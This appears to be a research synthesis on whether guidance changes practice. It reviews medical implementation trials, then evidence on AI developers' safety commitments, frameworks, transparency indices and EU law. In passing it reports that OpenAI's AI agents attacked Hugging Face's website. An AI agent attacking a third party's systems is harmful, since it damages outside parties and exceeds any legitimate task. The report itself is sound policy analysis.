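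*Tailored interventions to address determinants of practice*, the Cochrane update of February 2026, covers 79 randomized trials. Of these, 35 compared a tailored strategy with an untailored one, and 44 compared a tailored strategy with no strategy. The reviewers pooled about half of the trials. The table converts the resulting odds ratios into percentage points for three starting levels, using the formula given earlier.

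| Share already getting recommended care | Gain over an untailored strategy (odds ratio 1.49) | Gain over no strategy (odds ratio 1.34) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7 points | 5 points |
| 50% | 10 points | 7 points |
| 80% | 6 points | 4 points |

At a starting level of 50%, the confidence interval for the effect is 6 to 14 percentage points compared with untailored strategies and 4 to 10 points compared with no strategy. The reviewers call both effects slight, although 10 points would be an excellent result for most interventions.

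An untailored strategy is unlikely to be worse than no strategy, even though tailoring showed a larger benefit over untailored strategies than over no strategy. The two odds ratios come from different sets of trials, and their confidence intervals overlap widely (1.26 to 1.75 and 1.17 to 1.53). Some of the benefit may also have come from giving the tailored groups a more intensive program.

When a trial reported several outcomes, the reviewers used the least favorable one for their main analysis. Using the most favorable one instead raised the odds ratio from 1.49 to 1.74 against untailored strategies and from 1.34 to 1.51 against no strategy. The main figures are therefore cautious. Tailoring probably helps, but results varied so much between trials that anyone starting a new program can't count on a gain of 7 or 10 points.

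### Paying for the recommended care

Payment can remove obstacles that information, feedback and reminders leave in place. A clinic might use the money to hire a nurse to counsel patients, or to replace income it loses by ordering fewer scans. Britain, for example, pays general practices for meeting quality targets.

The evidence for payment is weaker than for feedback because governments and insurers often introduce payment schemes everywhere at once, without a control group. Mendelson and colleagues reviewed 69 studies of these schemes in a 2017 paper in the Annals of Internal Medicine. They found low-strength evidence that payment can improve care outside hospitals over two or three years, but no consistent improvement in patients' health. Many of the favorable studies came from Britain, where payments were larger than in the United States.

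Payment also gives practices a reason to improve their records. If a practice earns money for every patient it advises to quit smoking, it may advise more patients, or it may start recording advice it was already giving. Both raise measured adherence, but only the first changes the care patients receive. Paying for some kinds of care can also draw doctors' time away from others.

### Why a leaflet can look better than feedback

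The reviews' main estimates for each lever appear below, with printed materials for comparison.

| Lever | Obstacle it mainly addresses | Estimated gain | Type of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed materials | Not knowing the recommendation | 4 points | Median |
| Audit and feedback | Overestimating one's own adherence | 2.7 points; 6.2 points | Median; weighted mean |
| Computerized decision support | Forgetting or overlooking a patient | 5.8 points | Pooled average |
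| Educational meetings | Lack of knowledge or skill | About 7 points | Pooled average |
| Outreach visits | Disagreement and doubt | 5.6 points | Median |
| Local opinion leaders | Disagreement and colleagues' expectations | 10.8 points | Median |
| Tailored strategies | Whatever the team identifies | 7 points from a 50% starting level | Converted odds ratio |
| Payment | Lack of time, staff or money | No reliable overall figure | |

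Weighted averages favor feedback over printed materials, since the largest pooled analysis of printed materials in primary care found an effect close to zero. Medians favor printed materials, which also save the cost of measuring clinicians' practice. The weighted averages are somewhat better evidence because they give more weight to large trials, such as those in Ontario, but they too come from different doctors and different tasks.

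Differences in starting adherence also distort the comparison. If feedback multiplies the odds of recommended care by 1.47, Cochrane's pooled estimate, it will raise adherence from 50% to 60%, but only from 90% to 93%. A leaflet that multiplies the odds by 1.17 will raise adherence from 50% to 54%. If we tested the feedback on doctors who started at 90% and the leaflet on doctors who started at 50%, the leaflet would appear more effective, with a gain of 4 points compared with 3. The reviews don't match trials by starting level, and Cochrane found that feedback had larger effects where initial performance was lower.

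A low starting rate can also limit the gain. Ivers and Foy describe a trial in 144 general practices in West Yorkshire that used feedback, visits and computerized support to reduce high-risk prescribing. The rate fell from 7.2% to 5.2%. That is only 2 percentage points, but it is more than a quarter of the high-risk prescribing, and even a perfect program could not have lowered the rate by more than 7.2 points.

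The control groups in feedback trials and printed-material trials may also differ. Ivers and Foy point out that organizations usually choose feedback when doctors already accept a recommendation but don't follow it well enough. Many doctors in feedback trials have therefore probably seen the guideline already, so these trials measure what feedback adds after publication alone has failed to change practice enough. Trials of printed materials can include recommendations that are new to doctors, which should be easier to get results with.

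Other differences favor feedback. In the Cochrane review, 56% of the study arms included education for clinicians and 15% included reminders, so some of the improvement attributed to feedback may have come from these other strategies. The reviewers also judged 39% of the trials to be at high risk of bias. These problems make it hard to tell how much feedback alone adds, but they don't make the leaflet's 4-point figure more reliable.

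### What direct comparisons found

The fairest way to compare active methods with passive dissemination is to randomize doctors to one or the other. Pinto, Heleno and colleagues did this with 239 family doctors in 38 practices around Lisbon (*Effectiveness of educational outreach visits compared with usual guideline dissemination*, 2018). The Portuguese health authority had put three prescribing guidelines on its website. Doctors in the intervention group received a 15- to 20-minute visit about each guideline, while the control group had only the published versions.

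The visitors completed 322 of the 360 planned visits and reported delivering the full content in almost all of them. But 18 months later, omeprazole, the recommended stomach drug, made up 46.3% of prescriptions in its class in the group that received visits and 47.2% in the control group. The share of COX-2 inhibitors, a type of painkiller that the guidelines were meant to limit, was 12.1% in the visited group and 13.1% in the control group. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the visits did not reduce drug costs.

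The trial weakens the case for outreach visits, but it doesn't show that they are no better than a website. The researchers designed it to detect a difference of 5 points, and the published averages are compatible with gains of about 3 points for omeprazole and 4 for COX-2 inhibitors, or more after allowing for similarities between doctors in the same practice. Even the control doctors worked in a system that does much more than publish guidelines, so the trial tested what visits add to that system. Portuguese prescribing software displays the guidelines, practices can audit prescribing against them, and 221 of the 239 doctors worked in a type of practice that can earn performance payments.

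Ivers and Foy describe a trial in Kenya that compared two packages of support in eight rural hospitals. Four hospitals received guidelines, lectures, written feedback and aids such as dosing charts. The other four received guidelines, aids, face-to-face feedback, supervision and a local facilitator who helped solve problems. After 18 months, 89.2% of children in the second group received the antibiotic gentamicin once a day as recommended, compared with 74.4% in the first. Among children with severe dehydration, 67.2% in the second group received adequate fluids, compared with 40.6% in the first. These differences are large, but eight hospitals is a very small sample, and the trial doesn't show which part of the more intensive package produced them.

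In eight trials that compared outreach visits with another active lever, usually audit and feedback, Cochrane found the visits slightly better. Small changes to feedback can matter too. Sacarny and colleagues describe an American trial from the 1990s in which every doctor received a letter with their quality scores, and some letters also showed the scores of top-performing peers. Adding the peer scores raised patients' odds of getting a flu vaccine by 57%, enough to increase vaccination from 50% to 61%.

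Active methods therefore did better in several direct comparisons, but not in all. "Active" is also too broad a category to help in choosing a program. Opinion leaders and feedback are both active, but only opinion leaders changed practice in the cesarean trial.

### Do several levers work better than one?

Reviewers have disagreed for more than twenty years about whether combining interventions works better than using one alone. Combining them seems sensible because a recommendation can fail for several reasons. A colleague might persuade a doctor who disagrees with the recommendation, which a reminder won't do, but she may still need a reminder months later when she forgets and the colleague isn't there.

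Grimshaw and Eccles found no sign that combined strategies work better than single ones. Thirteen trials of combined strategies that included outreach visits had a median gain of 6.0 points, less than the median for reminders alone. Four years later, *The effectiveness of clinical guideline implementation strategies*, an overview of 33 reviews covering 714 studies, concluded that successful strategies should combine several elements. That seems to contradict the earlier finding, but the overview's abstract lists combined strategies, interactive education and reminders all as effective, and a combination can be effective without being better than its best component.

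Some reviews did compare combined strategies with single ones. *Effective implementation of research into practice*, an overview of systematic reviews, includes a 2005 review of antibiotic prescribing by Arnold and a colleague, which found moderate changes from combined strategies and small changes from single ones. Findings from reviews on psychiatric guidelines and pneumonia also tended to favor combinations, but most of the studies behind all three reviews had methodological weaknesses or varied in quality. Cochrane's current review of feedback also found larger effects when more strategies accompanied the feedback.

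Much of this disagreement comes from comparing different trials. Researchers often choose a combination because they expect a problem to be difficult, which would make combinations look weaker than they are. They may also have more money and more cooperative hospitals for an elaborate program, which would make combinations look stronger. Counting components is also a crude measure, since a lecture, a leaflet and a poster count as three components but all address lack of knowledge.

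A factorial trial avoids these problems by randomly assigning doctors to one intervention, another, both or neither. In the Ontario newsletter trials, which used a simple version of this design, an article and a card together did no better than either alone. This is unsurprising, since both were printed messages with the same recommendation. A more informative trial would combine interventions that address different obstacles, such as reminders and payment for staff time.

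Until there are more such trials, successful programs can show that a combination works but not whether every part is necessary. In a trial in 25 Chinese hospitals, also described by Ivers and Foy, doctors received antibiotic guidelines and training, colleagues reviewed their prescribing every month, and parents received brief education. Doctors with the highest prescribing rates had to explain why they hadn't followed the guidelines. Antibiotic prescribing for children with upper respiratory infections fell from 82% to 40%, compared with 75% to 70% under usual care. After adjustment, the program reduced prescribing by 29 percentage points, far more than the average for any single intervention. The monthly reviews may have caused most of the reduction, or doctors may have found it easier to refuse antibiotics because parents had stopped expecting them.

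The West Yorkshire program had a narrower effect. It reduced dangerous prescribing, which doctors could control, but did not improve diabetes control, which also depends on patients. The team later adapted the feedback part for opioid prescribing and sent it to 316 practices. Opioid prescribing there had been rising but began to fall, and about 15,000 fewer patients were prescribed the drugs. For opioid prescribing, at least, feedback seems to have worked without the program's other parts.

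## Whether published AI safety guidance changes what developers do

The trials of mailings, feedback and visits all studied clinicians. The audience for AI safety syntheses is a small number of companies and their specialists, and publication might influence them more or less than it influences clinicians. The direct evidence consists of a survey of experts, an experiment with software developers, and assessments of what companies did after making public commitments. None of the researchers sent a synthesis to some AI developers and withheld it from others, as the Ontario researchers did with family doctors, so their results don't show how much difference such a document makes.

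### How far the medical evidence carries over

Frontier developers are much easier to reach than doctors. By November 2025, at least 12 AI companies had published or announced safety policies for their most advanced models, according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The writer of a synthesis could email the responsible staff at all 12 in an afternoon, or even visit them, while no guideline panel could visit every family doctor. The readers are also specialists who can judge the research themselves, and some help write the guidance through bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of large developers.

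These advantages mostly improve awareness, but in medicine recommendations often fail at a later stage, as the hepatitis B vaccine recommendation did. If a company's own staff helped draft a document, they probably already know most of what is in it.

A doctor has to remember a recommendation at every visit, whereas an AI company that builds a filter for dangerous requests can run it automatically on every request. Forgetting and habit should therefore cause fewer lapses once a company has adopted a technical safeguard.

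Getting a company to adopt safety guidance is harder than getting its employees to agree with it. A doctor who finds a clinical guideline convincing can usually follow it with her next patient, but an AI researcher who finds a synthesis of safety guidance convincing usually can't postpone a product launch, because that decision belongs to executives who may not have read it. A survey of whether employees know about the guidance and agree with it may therefore be a poor predictor of what the company will do.

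Commercial rivalry makes that decision harder. Suppose two companies could each adopt a safeguard for $10 million, and each values the reduction in risk at $25 million per adopter. If only one adopts it, that company releases its model later and loses $100 million in sales to the other. If both adopted it, each would gain $40 million. But whatever its rival does, each company is $85 million better off without the safeguard. A synthesis that accurately describes the benefits won't change their decisions, because the example assumes they already know them. Doctors face some financial pressures too, but a doctor who prescribes a cheap blood pressure drug doesn't lose her patients to colleagues who prescribe expensive ones.

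AI safety syntheses also have less evidence to offer than medical ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), one such synthesis, lists research gaps that include how well safeguards work in real use and how to get developers to adopt them. Findings can also go out of date quickly. Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, says that it supported a long laboratory trial on biological risks but that the results remained ambiguous, especially because more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. A blood pressure drug, by contrast, is the same drug ten years after its trial. Developers may therefore have better reasons to hesitate over a recommendation than doctors have to ignore a well-tested one.

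Finally, outsiders can't observe most of what developers do. They have no equivalent of Ontario's insurance records to show how thoroughly a company tested a model or who can copy it.

Researchers would have trouble running a mailing trial even if every company cooperated. Suppose they sent a synthesis to six of 12 companies, chosen at random, and four of the six adopted a recommended safeguard while none of the others did. Even an effect that large would fall just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06 on Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples). The other six companies could also read the synthesis online. A trial would be more practical with individual engineers, or with the many smaller companies that build products on these models.

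### What experts agreed on in 2023

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey on 50 practices for companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Of the 92 experts invited from these companies, universities and civil society, 51 responded. On average, 85.2% agreed that companies should adopt each practice and 4.6% disagreed. Agreement reached 98% for several practices, including risk assessments before release, tests for dangerous capabilities, outside audits of models, and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

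People who worked at the companies favored such practices most, with an average agreement of 1.54 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 1.36 in civil society and 1.16 in academia. These employees, at least, already thought the practices were a good idea. The Ontario doctors were in a similar position when the newsletter urged them to refer patients for eye screening.

Support was weaker for some practices that involve competitors. Notifying other labs had the lowest average score of the 50 practices, at 0.4, and letting labs scrutinize one another's work scored 0.7. Experts might doubt these practices for other reasons, and many answered "I don't know", but the pattern is consistent with rivalry making some recommendations harder to accept.

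The survey can't show that published guidance had convinced anyone. Schuett and colleagues took many of the 50 statements from what companies already did or planned to do, so some of the agreement was approval of existing practice. They also selected the experts themselves, partly for their availability. Respondents rated each practice separately, so they didn't have to choose between practices or weigh one against a delayed release. The results are now mainly of historical interest, since the survey took place four months before Anthropic first published its safety policy.

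### An experiment with a code of ethics

A study of ordinary software development is a closer parallel to a mailing trial. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM’s Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society. The participants were 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States, most of them over 40.

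Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as a lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the others that it was based on the ACM code, showed them a short version and gave them a link to the full text. Everyone then read 11 vignettes, which were short dilemmas about subjects such as collecting users' data, reporting problems and being honest with customers. For each, they chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

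The code made no statistically significant difference to students' or professionals' answers to any vignette. The researchers tracked whether students had opened the code or spent at least 30 seconds on the background page. Excluding the two students who had done neither did not change the result.

The experiment was too small to detect an effect as small as that of mailed guidelines. With 49 professionals in one group and 56 in the other, a difference on any one vignette had to be about 20 percentage points to be significant, and larger after correcting for the 11 vignettes tested. One vignette resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software disguised cars' emissions during inspections. Of the professionals who had seen the code of ethics, 43% chose to write software that would evade a test, compared with 38% of those who had not. The confidence interval for that difference runs from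 13 points fewer to 24 points more, which rules out a dramatic improvement but is compatible with a useful one.

Several features of the design could also have hidden an effect. The control group had read that the company valued ethics, so the experiment compared a specific code with a general reminder. Some vignettes left little room for improvement. In one, nearly everyone declined to copy company data onto a personal hard drive, with or without the code. McNamara and colleagues also measured what people said they would do rather than what they did. Earlier experiments on codes of ethics in other fields used simulated decisions too. The researchers cite six that found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code and two that found no significant effect.

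The ACM code of ethics consists of general principles, whereas a specialist might learn from a safety synthesis that a particular test misses a particular danger. That would be new information for some readers, and in medicine new information has sometimes changed practice quickly. The experiment is therefore better evidence about reminding developers of principles they already accept than about giving them new information.

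One unplanned comparison did find a difference. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal after the questionnaire had chosen to write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. The comparison wasn't randomized, so students who followed such news may have been more careful to begin with.

### Conduct after the White House commitments

In 2023, the White House persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust, and Apple joined them in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided these commitments into 30 indicators and scored all 16 companies on each. A company got a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it did what the indicator required.

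Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. Companies scored highest where disclosure also helped to sell the product. The table shows how many companies earned a point on each of six indicators. The last column covers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, the developers that Schuett and colleagues treated as AGI labs.

| What the company had documented | All 16 companies | Five leading developers |
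|---|---|---|
| Reporting what its models can do | 16 | 5 |
| Red teaming by outsiders | 8 | 4 |
| Red teaming by its own staff | 7 | 5 |
| Reporting safety evaluations | 5 | 4 |
| Red teaming for every risk area in the commitments | 2 | 2 |
| Sharing non-public safety information with governments | 2 | 2 |

The leading developers had documented more than the others, which fits the strong support for testing among their employees in the 2023 survey. But only two of the five, OpenAI and Anthropic, showed that their red teaming covered all the risks they had promised to consider. A company can do red teaming as promised and still leave out many of those risks, just as a doctor can approve of a guideline and apply it to only some of the patients it covers.

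Scores were lowest for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without its safeguards. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17% in one place and 23% in another because they list Palantir's score as 0% in the text and 100% in the detailed results. Both averages are low, but companies have a good reason not to publish details of their security.

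The highest average, 92%, was for watermarks and other ways of marking content as AI-generated. Half of the companies made no audio or image models and so met this commitment automatically. The other half averaged 84%, which was still higher than the average for any other commitment.

These scores measure what companies documented, so they can understate or overstate what companies do. A company that tests its models carefully but says nothing gets no credit, while another can earn a point with a favorable description of its own work that nobody outside has checked. The scoring also required considerable judgment. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team then settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the wording of the commitments, such as the promise to "advance privacy". Dutch doctors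 followed vague recommendations much less often than clear ones, and it is hard even to tell whether a company has kept a vague promise.

The study also can't show how much the commitments changed what companies did. Wang and colleagues had no scores from before 2023 and no comparison group, so a company may have earned many of its points for things it would have done anyway. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that signed two months later, and the researchers suspect that the first group's practices already fit the commitments better. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores. The Forum publishes technical reports partly to help companies keep such commitments, but its members are also among the largest developers, with the most staff and public attention, so the scores can't show how much the reports helped.

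### Published safety frameworks

Since 2023, companies have also written more detailed policies, known as frontier safety frameworks. Most contain conditional promises, such as a promise to add specified security measures and monitoring if tests show that a model could give a novice meaningful help with making biological weapons. At least 12 companies had such a framework by November 2025, and over half of them had announced it that year. This adoption was fast compared with that of most clinical guidelines.

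Adherence is harder to judge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the effectiveness of these frameworks uncertain. Outside checks on whether companies follow them remain limited because most frameworks are recent, little information is public and there are no standard external audits. The report also notes that, unlike safety standards in aviation and nuclear power, the frameworks rarely set numerical limits on acceptable risk. Without such limits, a company can more easily decide that a new model's risk is acceptable.

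Companies have acted on their frameworks in some cases. In 2025, several developers announced that a new model had set off an early warning or that they could not rule out that it had crossed a threshold, and they applied stronger safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic did so in May, and says its policy led it to develop better filters for dangerous requests. These are the companies' own accounts, but users could encounter the safeguards themselves, so the safeguards are better evidence than stated intentions.

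Companies also report their own progress. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal the company set in February 2026, which was to find ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward program combined. The deadline was January 1, 2027, and Anthropic reports that it met the goal on October 6, 2026. Publishing the goal may have helped staff get the time and money to meet it. But Anthropic chose the goal, was moderately confident from the start that it could reach it, and compared the results itself, so its report deserves the same caution as doctors' accounts of their own adherence to guidelines.

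### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI, the policy's central promise was that the company would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic retained a version of this promise through several revisions, then removed it in a complete rewrite that took effect on February 24, 2026.

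The company's main reason was competition. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a collective action problem, in which the overall risk depends on what all developers do. If one company paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would no longer be able to do safety research on advanced models. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

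Anthropic gave other reasons too. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened the case for asking other companies and governments to act. Governments had moved slowly on safety and were putting more weight on competitiveness. A single company might also be unable to provide some of the safeguards that future models would need. Anthropic cites RAND research that concluded that protecting model weights against the most capable states was not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

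The new policy lists Anthropic's own plans in one column and its recommendations for the whole industry in another. For AI systems that could greatly accelerate scientific research, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that even teams backed by the most powerful states could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. In its own plans, it promises ambitious research projects on security but doesn't guarantee that it will meet that standard. Anthropic says of the industry recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The company wrote both columns, so lack of awareness or agreement can't explain the gap between them.

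Anthropic retained some of its promises to delay. It says it will hold back a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. It also promises to match competitors' safety measures if there is strong evidence that all of them have contained catastrophic risk. In the earlier example of two companies and a safeguard, the second promise would help only if each company could verify what the other had done.

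The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic broke promises that others had relied on, and that this will make it harder for developers and governments to trust one another. He credits Anthropic with announcing the change in advance. He accepts that a promise can be a mistake, but thinks a company should still face consequences for withdrawing it.

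It is hard to know how much of the change competition explains. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it would pause while less careful rivals went ahead. Blaming competitors is also more respectable than admitting to wanting revenue. Still, the sequence of events fits the competitive explanation. Anthropic kept to its policy while the safeguards were affordable, and gave up the pledge when it expected them to become much more expensive. Because this is one company's decision about its own policy, it shows how a commitment can fail after adoption, but not how often that happens.

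At the end of November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models and moved early training of its next model from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic had withdrawn its original pledge nine months earlier, so the pledge can't have caused this pause. Scripps News reports that the announcement followed months of growing concern after AI agents from OpenAI attacked the website of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic called the delay proactive and said it was not a response to an incident of its own.

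In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay announcing the delay, Anthropic's chief executive writes that safety depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back (Amodei, 2026). He considers voluntary commitments insufficient by themselves (Business Today, *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*). He proposes legislation that would, among other things, make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait on its own. The shorter wait may just be an experiment, but it is also what one would expect from a company worried about falling behind.

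### The case for indirect influence

Even if developers don't act on a synthesis when they read it, it could still affect them through other people. Schuett and colleagues describe a simple path in which companies try out different safety practices, the better ones become accepted as best practice, standards bodies write them down, and governments turn the standards into law. These steps can overlap. On this view, the most important readers may be the people who draft rules several years later, so asking whether the companies changed after publication is the wrong test.

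Safety frameworks seem to have followed much of this path. Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its own. Governments then began requiring frontier developers to publish such frameworks, through California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. GovAI describes company frameworks as a foundation for these laws, so the frameworks still influence the law even though Anthropic has dropped its own pledge to pause.

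Anthropic has an interest in claiming this influence, though, and the order of events doesn't prove it. The White House had obtained its commitments two months before Anthropic's first policy. In May 2024, 16 companies signed further safety commitments at a summit in Seoul, and many of the later frameworks came from those companies. Pressure from governments could have produced both the frameworks and the laws. The documents that spread were also company policies, which gave rivals and legislators a working example to copy, whereas a synthesis of research would first have to be turned into rules.

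Regulators may be more likely than companies to act on a synthesis of the evidence. The assumption that people fail to act because they lack information is more plausible for an official who has to write a rule about a technology she doesn't build. She also loses no sales by accepting a recommendation. But a synthesis can't supply everything she needs. The International AI Safety Report 2026 notes that policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test and monitor their models, much of which companies have never published.

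Guidance could also influence developers through the people they try to hire. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as saying that when a candidate joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Amodei says that after a few candidates have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. A synthesis could help by teaching researchers which practices to look for in an employer. The mechanism is believable because doctors also change more readily through respected colleagues than through printed text, but the only evidence for it here is an executive's recollection. Mowshowitz points out that candidates may praise a practice just because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would give other companies a false idea of its importance.

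Weaker standards can spread in the same ways. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), an analysis of AI governance, argues that when one developer lowers its standards, others have a market incentive to follow. If rivals copied Anthropic's first policy in 2023, they could also copy its decision to withdraw the pledge to pause.

The indirect route is slower and can fail at more steps, but it could reach more companies, including those that never read the synthesis. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a recommendation has a 50% chance of entering a standard, the standard has a 50% chance of becoming law, and companies follow the law half the time. A given company would then have about a 13% chance of following the recommendation. That would be better than a direct effect of 4 percentage points, but it assumes that none of these recommendations would have become law without the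 synthesis. If regulators would have adopted half of them anyway, the synthesis would add only about 6 points.

Researchers could estimate that share. When a synthesis comes out, they could list its recommendations alongside similar proposals that its writers considered and left out, then check a few years later which ones appear in standards and laws. If both sets appear equally often, the synthesis probably added little. If its recommendations appear more often, it may have influenced the rules, or its writers may have picked proposals that regulators already favored. Interviews with the people who drafted the rules could help separate these two explanations, if researchers checked the interviewees' recollections against early drafts and consultation papers.

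## What scoring, audits, law and incidents add for AI developers

AI developers are now subject to more than published guidance. Researchers score them in public, the European Union can fine them, American states have written rules for the largest of them, and six companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors. The evidence on these measures comes from before-and-after comparisons and from what companies and officials say, not from randomized trials. It therefore matters whether a measure has changed a company's documents (the codes it signs and the policies it publishes) or its practice (how it trains, tests or releases models).

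### Scoring what companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of how much they disclose about their foundation models, the large models on which developers build other products. One indicator is whether a company discloses how much computing power it used for training, and another is whether it names the outsiders who tested the model before release. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) presents the index as a way to encourage developers to share more. Scores let outsiders see what each company withholds, which gives companies a reason to be more open than their rivals.

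| Edition | Companies scored | Source of the information | Average score | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | The researchers' own search | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Reports from the companies | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Reports from 7 companies, the researchers' search for 6 | 41 | 95 |

The average score rose by 21 points between the first two editions. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) presents this as a sign that the index, together with other interventions, makes companies more transparent. Much of the rise came from a change in method. In 2024, the researchers asked companies for reports and published them, so a company could earn a point by revealing something for the first time. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies did this for 16.6 indicators on average. These disclosures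 were real, and the request for a report probably prompted many of them. But some of the new information only confirmed that a company had nothing to disclose, for example because it used no human labor to create training data.

The 17-point fall in 2025 is harder to interpret. The researchers kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged, adapted 36 from old ones and wrote 55 new ones. They also made some questions stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point by describing its model's abilities as broadly as "text generation", but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for. The researchers also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Only seven companies submitted reports, half as many as the year before.

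Comparing companies that took part both times removes some of these problems. Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Meta submitted reports in both years and faced the same new questions in 2025. Amazon's score fell by 2 points, Google's by 6, OpenAI's by 14 and Meta's by 29. A harder test could explain why all four scores fell, but it doesn't easily explain why Meta's fell 27 points more than Amazon's, so some companies had probably become more secretive. There is also direct evidence of this from AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, which disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

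Like the more successful feedback programs in medicine, the index shows each company its own results and lets it compare itself with the best performer and discuss the scores with the researchers. After seeing their first scores in 2025, companies clarified, corrected or updated their answers on an average of 18.9 indicators, and the average score rose by 9.7 points. These revisions made more information public, but they were more like contesting a score than changing how a company works.

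A company can decline to cooperate, unlike a doctor whose records an auditor can inspect. Microsoft submitted a report in 2024 but refused in 2025, and one company said its team was too busy. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle, and Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. The three top scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses, which may ask more questions than ordinary users do.

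This index scores published documents, so a higher score means that disclosure has improved. The model may be no safer, since a company can earn points for fully describing weak tests.

### Grading safety practices

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes closer to measuring safety. In its July edition, experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and preparation for existential threats. Anthropic ranked first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and Meta got a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba got a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company did better than a D+ in existential safety.

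Eight of these companies had also received grades the previous winter. Four companies' grades had since fallen, three were unchanged and only Meta's had improved. These changes give no sign that public grading was raising standards, but they don't rule out an effect, because there was no comparison group and grades might have fallen further without the index.

A ranking can also hide a decline shared by the leading companies. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). These companies still took the top four places, and Meta moved up two. A company that cares mainly about its rank can lower a standard without losing its place if its rivals lower theirs too.

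NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that seven experts set the grades using public data and information from the companies. Unlike a yes-or-no indicator, expert grades can reflect the quality of a policy, but other experts might grade the same policy differently. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey, so their low grades may partly reflect the missing answers. Mistral objected that the framework did not suit its approach of releasing models that users can download and modify.

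eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the grades also don't certify how safely a model performs in use. In early December, the July edition was still the latest on the Future of Life Institute's website. That edition appeared days before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so its grades don't reflect what companies changed afterwards.

### The European code of practice and the law behind it

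The European Union's AI Act attaches legal duties to guidance that companies could otherwise ignore. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. If a model could cause large-scale harm, its developer must also assess and reduce risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

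A separate code of practice explains how developers can meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that don't sign still have the same duties. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these companies, expects them to sign the code or comply with its three chapters in another way. By contrast, a doctor who doesn't follow a mailed guideline rarely has to show anyone an equally good alternative.

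The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to the European market, and fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Developers of older models generally have until August 2027 to comply (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026).

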